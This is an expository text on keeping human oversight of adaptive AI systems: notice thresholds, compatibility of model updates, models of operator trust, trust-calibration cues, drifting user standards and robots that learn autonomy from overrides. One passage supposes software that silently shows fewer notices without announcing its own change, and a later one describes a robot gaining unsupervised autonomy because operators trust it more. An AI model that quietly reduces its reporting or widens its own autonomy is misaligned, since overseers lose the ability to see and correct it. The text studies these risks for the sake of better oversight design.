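With the low threshold, 19 out of 20 notices waste the operator's time, and the operator will probably learn to dismiss them. With the high threshold, most notices are useful, but the operator misses an important change every week. These rates are invented, but the same trade-off generally arises when important changes are rare.

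A designer can use different thresholds for different kinds of change. The display could interrupt the operator immediately for changes that could cause harm, such as a drone accepting more risk. Other changes could go on a list that the operator reads at the start of a shift. The medium threshold would add one or two lines a day to this list, and Wednesday's warning about the hospital robot would fit there. The software could also combine related notices, so that six robots switching to the lift because of the same trolley trips would produce one line instead of six.

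The threshold should depend on the consequences of a change as well as its size. A rise of 0.08 in the robot's score on Monday did not change its route, but a rise of 0.05 on Thursday did. For most purposes, a good rule would apply only when the score is close to changing a decision, and would then depend on the consequences the new decision could have.

Supervisors should set the thresholds for showing notices themselves, or at least approve each change to them. If the software adjusted the thresholds by showing fewer notices of a kind that operators usually dismiss, it would be relying on implicit feedback that is ambiguous. An operator may dismiss a notice because it is useless or because three drones need attention at that moment. After a busy week, the software might stop reporting changes that the operator would want to know about, without announcing that its own behaviour had changed.

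## Experiments on trust in a system that keeps changing

Operators who know that a system has changed still have the habits they formed with the old version. Researchers have studied this mainly with games and simulators. The systems in those experiments did not learn from the participants' behaviour, so the evidence covers only how people adjust to a changed system.

### An improvement that moves the failures

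*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a person and an AI system can be less successful together after the system becomes more accurate. People who work with a system learn where it fails and check it there. If an update removes those failures but adds others elsewhere, they check in the wrong places.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors with elderly patients, and nobody tells her.

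The researchers tested the idea with a web game in which crowd workers sorted boxes into defective and sound ones with help from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could learn to judge the boxes, but workers could learn which ones Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. For each box, they either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average.

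Each worker sorted 150 boxes, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. In one group, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. In another group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. The first kind of update improved the team's results, but the second made them worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because workers had to relearn when it failed.

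The payments show how large the effect could be. The table assumes a worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin failed, and, in the third row, failures that have moved completely:

| Marvin | Boxes the worker computes | Earnings for 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% right | The 20 that Marvin gets wrong | $3.20 |
| 85% right, 15 of the old failures remain | The same 20 | $3.20 |
| 85% right, 15 new failures | The same 20 | $0.20 |
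| 85% right | The 15 that Marvin now gets wrong | $3.40 |

In the game, workers found out after every box whether they had been right. The doctor would have to wait up to 30 days to learn whether a patient came back, so she would take much longer to notice that the system was now failing on different kinds of patients.

### Compatibility of updates

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

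compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the old version is right on 80 and the new one on 88, but the new one is wrong on 12 of the 80 that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

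Compatibility is 68/80, or 0.85, although accuracy rose by eight points. An operator who had learned to check only the 20 difficult cases, and always corrected them, used to get all 100 right. With the same habits, the operator now checks 20 answers that are all correct and accepts 12 that are wrong. The team is right 88 times, no more often than the software alone. The paper's formula gives a score of 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right. The paper says the score is 0 when all the errors are new, but all 12 errors here are new and the score is 0.85.

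Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Every classifier improved, but average compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. This increase in training data is much larger than in most updates, so the scores are probably lower than a developer would usually see.

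Small updates can add up, however. Cursor releases four or five checkpoints a day. If each one broke 1% of what the previous one got right, and later ones didn't fix those errors, compatibility with the version from 20 releases earlier would be about 0.82, even though each update scored 0.99 against the one before it. It is more useful to compare the current version with the one the operator learned, which may be weeks old.

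The score also misses changes that don't affect whether the answer is right. The hospital robot's switch to the lift, for example, would have a compatibility of 1.

### Penalising new errors

A developer can train the new version to avoid errors the old one didn't make. Training normally minimises a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

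loss = L + λ × D

D is the same measure, but it covers only the cases the old version got right. An error on one of those cases therefore counts 1 + λ times. With a simple count of errors in place of the paper's graded measure, the choice between two candidate updates could look like this:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 88 | 84 |
| New errors | 12 | 0 |
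| Old errors that remain | 0 | 16 |
| Loss with λ = 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Loss with λ = 1 | 24 | 16 |

Without the penalty, training selects A. With λ = 1, it selects B, which is four points less accurate, but the operator who keeps checking the 20 familiar cases will catch all of B's errors and none of A's.

On the real data, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains meant sacrificing more accuracy. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's answers, but this also teaches it the old mistakes. They suggest that explaining how the model has changed could help with the remaining incompatibility, but the game compared different updates and did not test the effect of explaining them.

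*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, because an error matters most to people who have learned to trust the system in the kind of case where it occurs. One version of the penalty improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another. These "users" have labels such as "Husband" and "Unmarried", so they appear to be categories in a dataset rather than people who worked with the system.

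The penalty is harder to apply to a system that learns preferences from implicit feedback, because calculating D requires knowing which old answers were right. A thermostat's log shows which temperatures nobody changed, but some of those were too cold.

### Trust as a running total

Compatibility describes the update. To predict how an operator's trust will respond, a designer also needs a model of the operator. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. One number, α, grows with good experiences, and the other, β, grows with bad ones. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

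trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds another fixed weight to β. In an invented run, α starts at 100 and β at 50, a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50:

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.667 |
| Success | 120 | 50 | 0.706 |
| Success | 140 | 50 | 0.737 |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 0.583 |
| Success | 160 | 100 | 0.615 |

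It takes seven successes in a row to make up for this one failure. The model reproduces three regularities from earlier experiments. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* calls them continuity (trust depends on its level a moment earlier), negativity bias (failures affect trust more than successes do) and stabilisation (trust settles down with experience). Trust settles because each new event is added to a larger total and so changes the ratio less.

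Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, whose average age was 24. Each person steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' alerts helped with the search but were right only 70, 80 or 90% of the time. The participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. For each participant, the model learned from the other 38 people and from that participant's first ten reports, and after that it received one report in every ten. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The model didn't fit some people whose trust fluctuated strongly throughout, or four who almost always reported very low trust.

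The model assumes that the robot's reliability never changes, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. The assumption matters because the growing totals that make predicted trust stable also make it slow to respond. Take an operator who has watched a robot complete 90 of 100 tasks, and a newcomer who has never seen it work. The robot then starts to fail half the time. With the weights from the run above, the model predicts:

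| Tasks since the change | Trust of the experienced operator | Trust of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

After ten tasks, the experienced operator still trusts the robot far more than the newcomer does, because of 100 earlier tasks that are no longer good evidence about the robot. A designer could make old experience count less by shrinking both totals by 5% before each new event. The experienced operator's trust would then fall to about 0.53 within ten tasks. This experiment kept reliability constant, so it would take another, in which reliability changes, to test which version is closer to real people.

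A single number also can't represent that the workers in Marvin's game had learned to trust Marvin with some boxes and not with others. The model predicts that trust will rise when a system improves from 80 to 88 right answers, even if all the remaining errors are in places where nobody checks.

### Cues for people who rely too much or too little

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) changed a system's reliability during the experiment. They recruited members of the public online to inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road or examine a picture themselves. The researchers told them that people were right 75% of the time on average. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy dropped to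 50%.

The researchers define over-trust as relying on the machine when the person would do better, and under-trust as doing the task by hand when the machine would do better. Software can detect both from people's choices, without asking how much they trust the machine, as long as it can estimate whether the person or the machine is better at the task. In the experiment, it reported over-trust when someone chose the drone during the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

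It then gave a *trust calibration cue*, a signal that prompts the person to reconsider. One group saw a warning sign, one heard a falling tone, one read "This choice might not be a good idea" and one saw a cartoon drone. A fifth group got no cue. All five groups could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability throughout.

| Group | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
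|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people mostly kept relying on the drone, although they could hear the thunder and see the indicator fall. This supports the model's prediction that trust responds slowly, but these participants had only a few minutes of good experience with the drone, so habit or convenience may also explain it. Letting the drone inspect was faster, and they had a time limit. All four groups with a cue inspected significantly more roads by hand in the storm than in good weather. However, only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections in the storm than no cue did, perhaps because it was the only cue that mentioned the choice of whether to rely on the drone.

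The share of correct results was higher with the message, but this difference could be due to chance. There was a statistically significant improvement in how well participants distinguished roads with potholes from roads without. Only 116 of the 194 participants completed enough checkpoints to be counted, mostly because the others steered the drone off the route. The experiment tested only over-trust, so it provides no evidence that cues help people who rely on a machine too little.

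The cue also depended on information that the operator of a learning system usually lacks. The researchers knew the drone had become worse than a person because they had made it worse. If a system drifts unnoticed, its software will compare the operator's choices with an outdated estimate of the system's reliability and won't display a cue.

Later work addresses other weaknesses. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) argues that this method detects over-trust only after a run of poor choices, and proposes predicting it instead. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that determines whether to show a cue by estimating how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without it. *CRiDiT* (2026) displays warnings along with the gap between a score for the machine's trustworthiness and an estimate of the person's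 trust. So far it has been tested with 15 people, in a trial where a hidden researcher stood in for part of the system.

Prompting people to doubt a machine can make them trust it too little. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants worked with an overconfident AI and others with an underconfident one. With support, most of them noticed the miscalibration, but they then trusted the AI's predictions less and ignored good advice more often, which made their joint results with the AI worse.

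### Trust over weeks and months

Okamura and Yamada's participants had eight and a half minutes to finish, while a dispatcher works with the same robot for years. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show whether an effect persists. It cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its flaws.

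*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their trust had shifted towards relying on AI. For complex technical tasks, they may have come to rely on it more than their ability to check its answers justified. The evidence is self-reported. AI tools also improved quickly during these years, so some of the added reliance may have been reasonable.

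If trust grows with familiarity, an operator will check the system less the longer it has worked well. A gradual change in its behaviour could then go unnoticed for longer in the third year of use than in the third week.

### When the judges change and the system doesn't

People can also perceive a change that never happened. Half of the placebo group in Nest Labs' trial preferred one of two identical versions of the software, and nobody could confirm the forum user's suspicion that Composer had got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this possibility on a much larger scale in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

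The researchers used records from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and get answers from two anonymous language models. Visitors vote for one answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad, and only then see the models' names. Many of the models were fixed versions, such as dated releases that the vendor promised not to alter. The researchers selected the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, and compared votes on the same pair of models over time.

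| Votes on pairs of unchanged models | Change per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", whole period | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", January to August 2024 | +1.91 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", first vote of newcomers, by month of arrival | +1.25 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes for one answer, January to August 2024 | 0.00 |

Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years. The share of "both are bad" rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

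Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that each voter has a threshold for an acceptable answer and rejects both answers if neither meets it. If two answers deserve 6 and 7 points, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second, and a voter with a threshold of 8 rejects both. Both voters rank the answers the same way, which fits the last row of the table. The rise among newcomers suggests that people had already got used to better AI elsewhere. Voters did not become harsher right after seeing a strong model, so their standards seem to change slowly.

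Harder prompts could produce the same rise. The researchers controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and the trend hardly changed. On easy English prompts it was still 1.30 points a month. But the researchers had no access to the text of the prompts, so they couldn't rule out that users became more demanding in ways the labels don't capture. A vendor could also have changed how it ran a fixed model, but the trend was at least as strong for models whose weights anyone can download. The record identifies voters by network address, which several people may share.

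Complaints also increase after real changes. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports De Freitas and colleagues' study of 54,861 Reddit posts. In the month after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. After the companionship app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, the share of negative posts about it rose from 13% to 38%. Such large, sudden jumps are hard to attribute to slowly rising standards, which added less than two points a month on Chatbot Arena. But an operator who hears a few more complaints each month can't tell from them whether the system or its users have changed.

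### Test first, then explain

An operator who asks why an assistant has got worse may be asking about a change that didn't occur. A learning system has always received some signals recently, so software that lists them will produce a plausible-looking answer even if nothing changed. The first step should therefore be to test whether the assistant has changed by comparing it with something that has stayed the same.

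An engineer can check whether the system has changed by comparing a saved version with the current one on the same stored inputs, as in model diffing. The engineer can also check whether the raters have changed by mixing the saved version's answers with current ones and having people rate both without knowing which is which. Suppose the share of bad ratings for an assistant rises from 15% to 23% in a year, while the share for the saved answers rises from 16% to 23%. A change in the raters then probably explains seven of the eight points.

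Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that shift from the votes on the model. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, close to the zero expected for models that never changed.

Comparing two versions during the same period has a similar advantage. Cursor tested its retrained Composer against the older model at the same time, so rising standards would have affected both groups. A company that only compares this month's dissatisfied replies with last year's can't tell whether the model or users' standards changed. Cursor's customers can't run either test because they can't go back to an earlier checkpoint.

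### Feedback that shifts with trust

When a system learns from people's reactions, a change in the people who judge it eventually changes its behaviour. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes robots and cars that learn how much they may do alone. The paper defines four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the system must ask before it acts. At the third, it may act while a person watches, and at the highest, it acts unsupervised. The system records whether people approve, refuse or override its actions, and uses these records to choose the least burdensome suitable level for each situation.

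An override is implicit feedback when the operator only wants to stop the robot now. The system uses past data to estimate how likely each reaction is. In the formal model, this probability depends on the situation, the action, and the levels of autonomy before and during the action, but not on the date or how much the operator trusts the system. Estimates from last year's overrides are therefore valid only if operators would still react the same way today.

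*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested drivers in a simulator with a car that could drive itself for stretches. Drivers' trust fell immediately after a failure but later recovered fully. When the simulated risk was high, they trusted the car less, watched it more and took over more often. Everyone drove the low-risk session first, so the order may have contributed to this difference. Either way, a car that learned from takeovers could have treated the extra ones as a sign that its driving had got worse.

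A simple calculation shows how much trust alone could change the signals. If e is the share of the robot's actions that are wrong, m the share of wrong actions the operator stops, and u the share of correct actions the operator stops needlessly, then

override rate = e × m + (1 − e) × u

In this invented case, the robot makes the same number of errors in both periods:

| | First month, low trust | Sixth month, high trust |
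|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions (e) | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong actions that the operator stops (m) | 90% | 40% |
| Correct actions that the operator stops (u) | 10% | 1% |
| Override rate | 18% | 4.9% |

Basich and colleagues call the highest level a system can handle without overrides its "true competence". By that standard, this robot has become much more competent, although it makes as many mistakes as before. As a safeguard, their system must ask a person's permission before it tries a level it isn't yet allowed to use. But that person may be the same operator whose trust has grown. Once the robot works unsupervised, it gets no overrides.

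An incompatible update adds to the problem. In the example with 100 cases, the operator accepted 12 new errors because the old version had been right on those cases. A system that treats acceptance as approval would learn that those 12 answers were good. Trust calibration cues also affect the record. In the pothole experiment, the written message led people to choose manual inspection far more often. A system that learned from these choices would have to record which choices a cue had prompted.

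The remedy is the same as for the voters on Chatbot Arena. Each month, someone other than the operator could review a random sample of the robot's actions, including those nobody stopped, using the same criteria each time. If the reviewer finds errors in 10% of them both before and after overrides fall, the drop comes from a change in the operator. It would then be accurate to explain the robot's new independence by saying that the operator now overrides it in 5% of cases instead of 18%, but not by saying that it has become more reliable.
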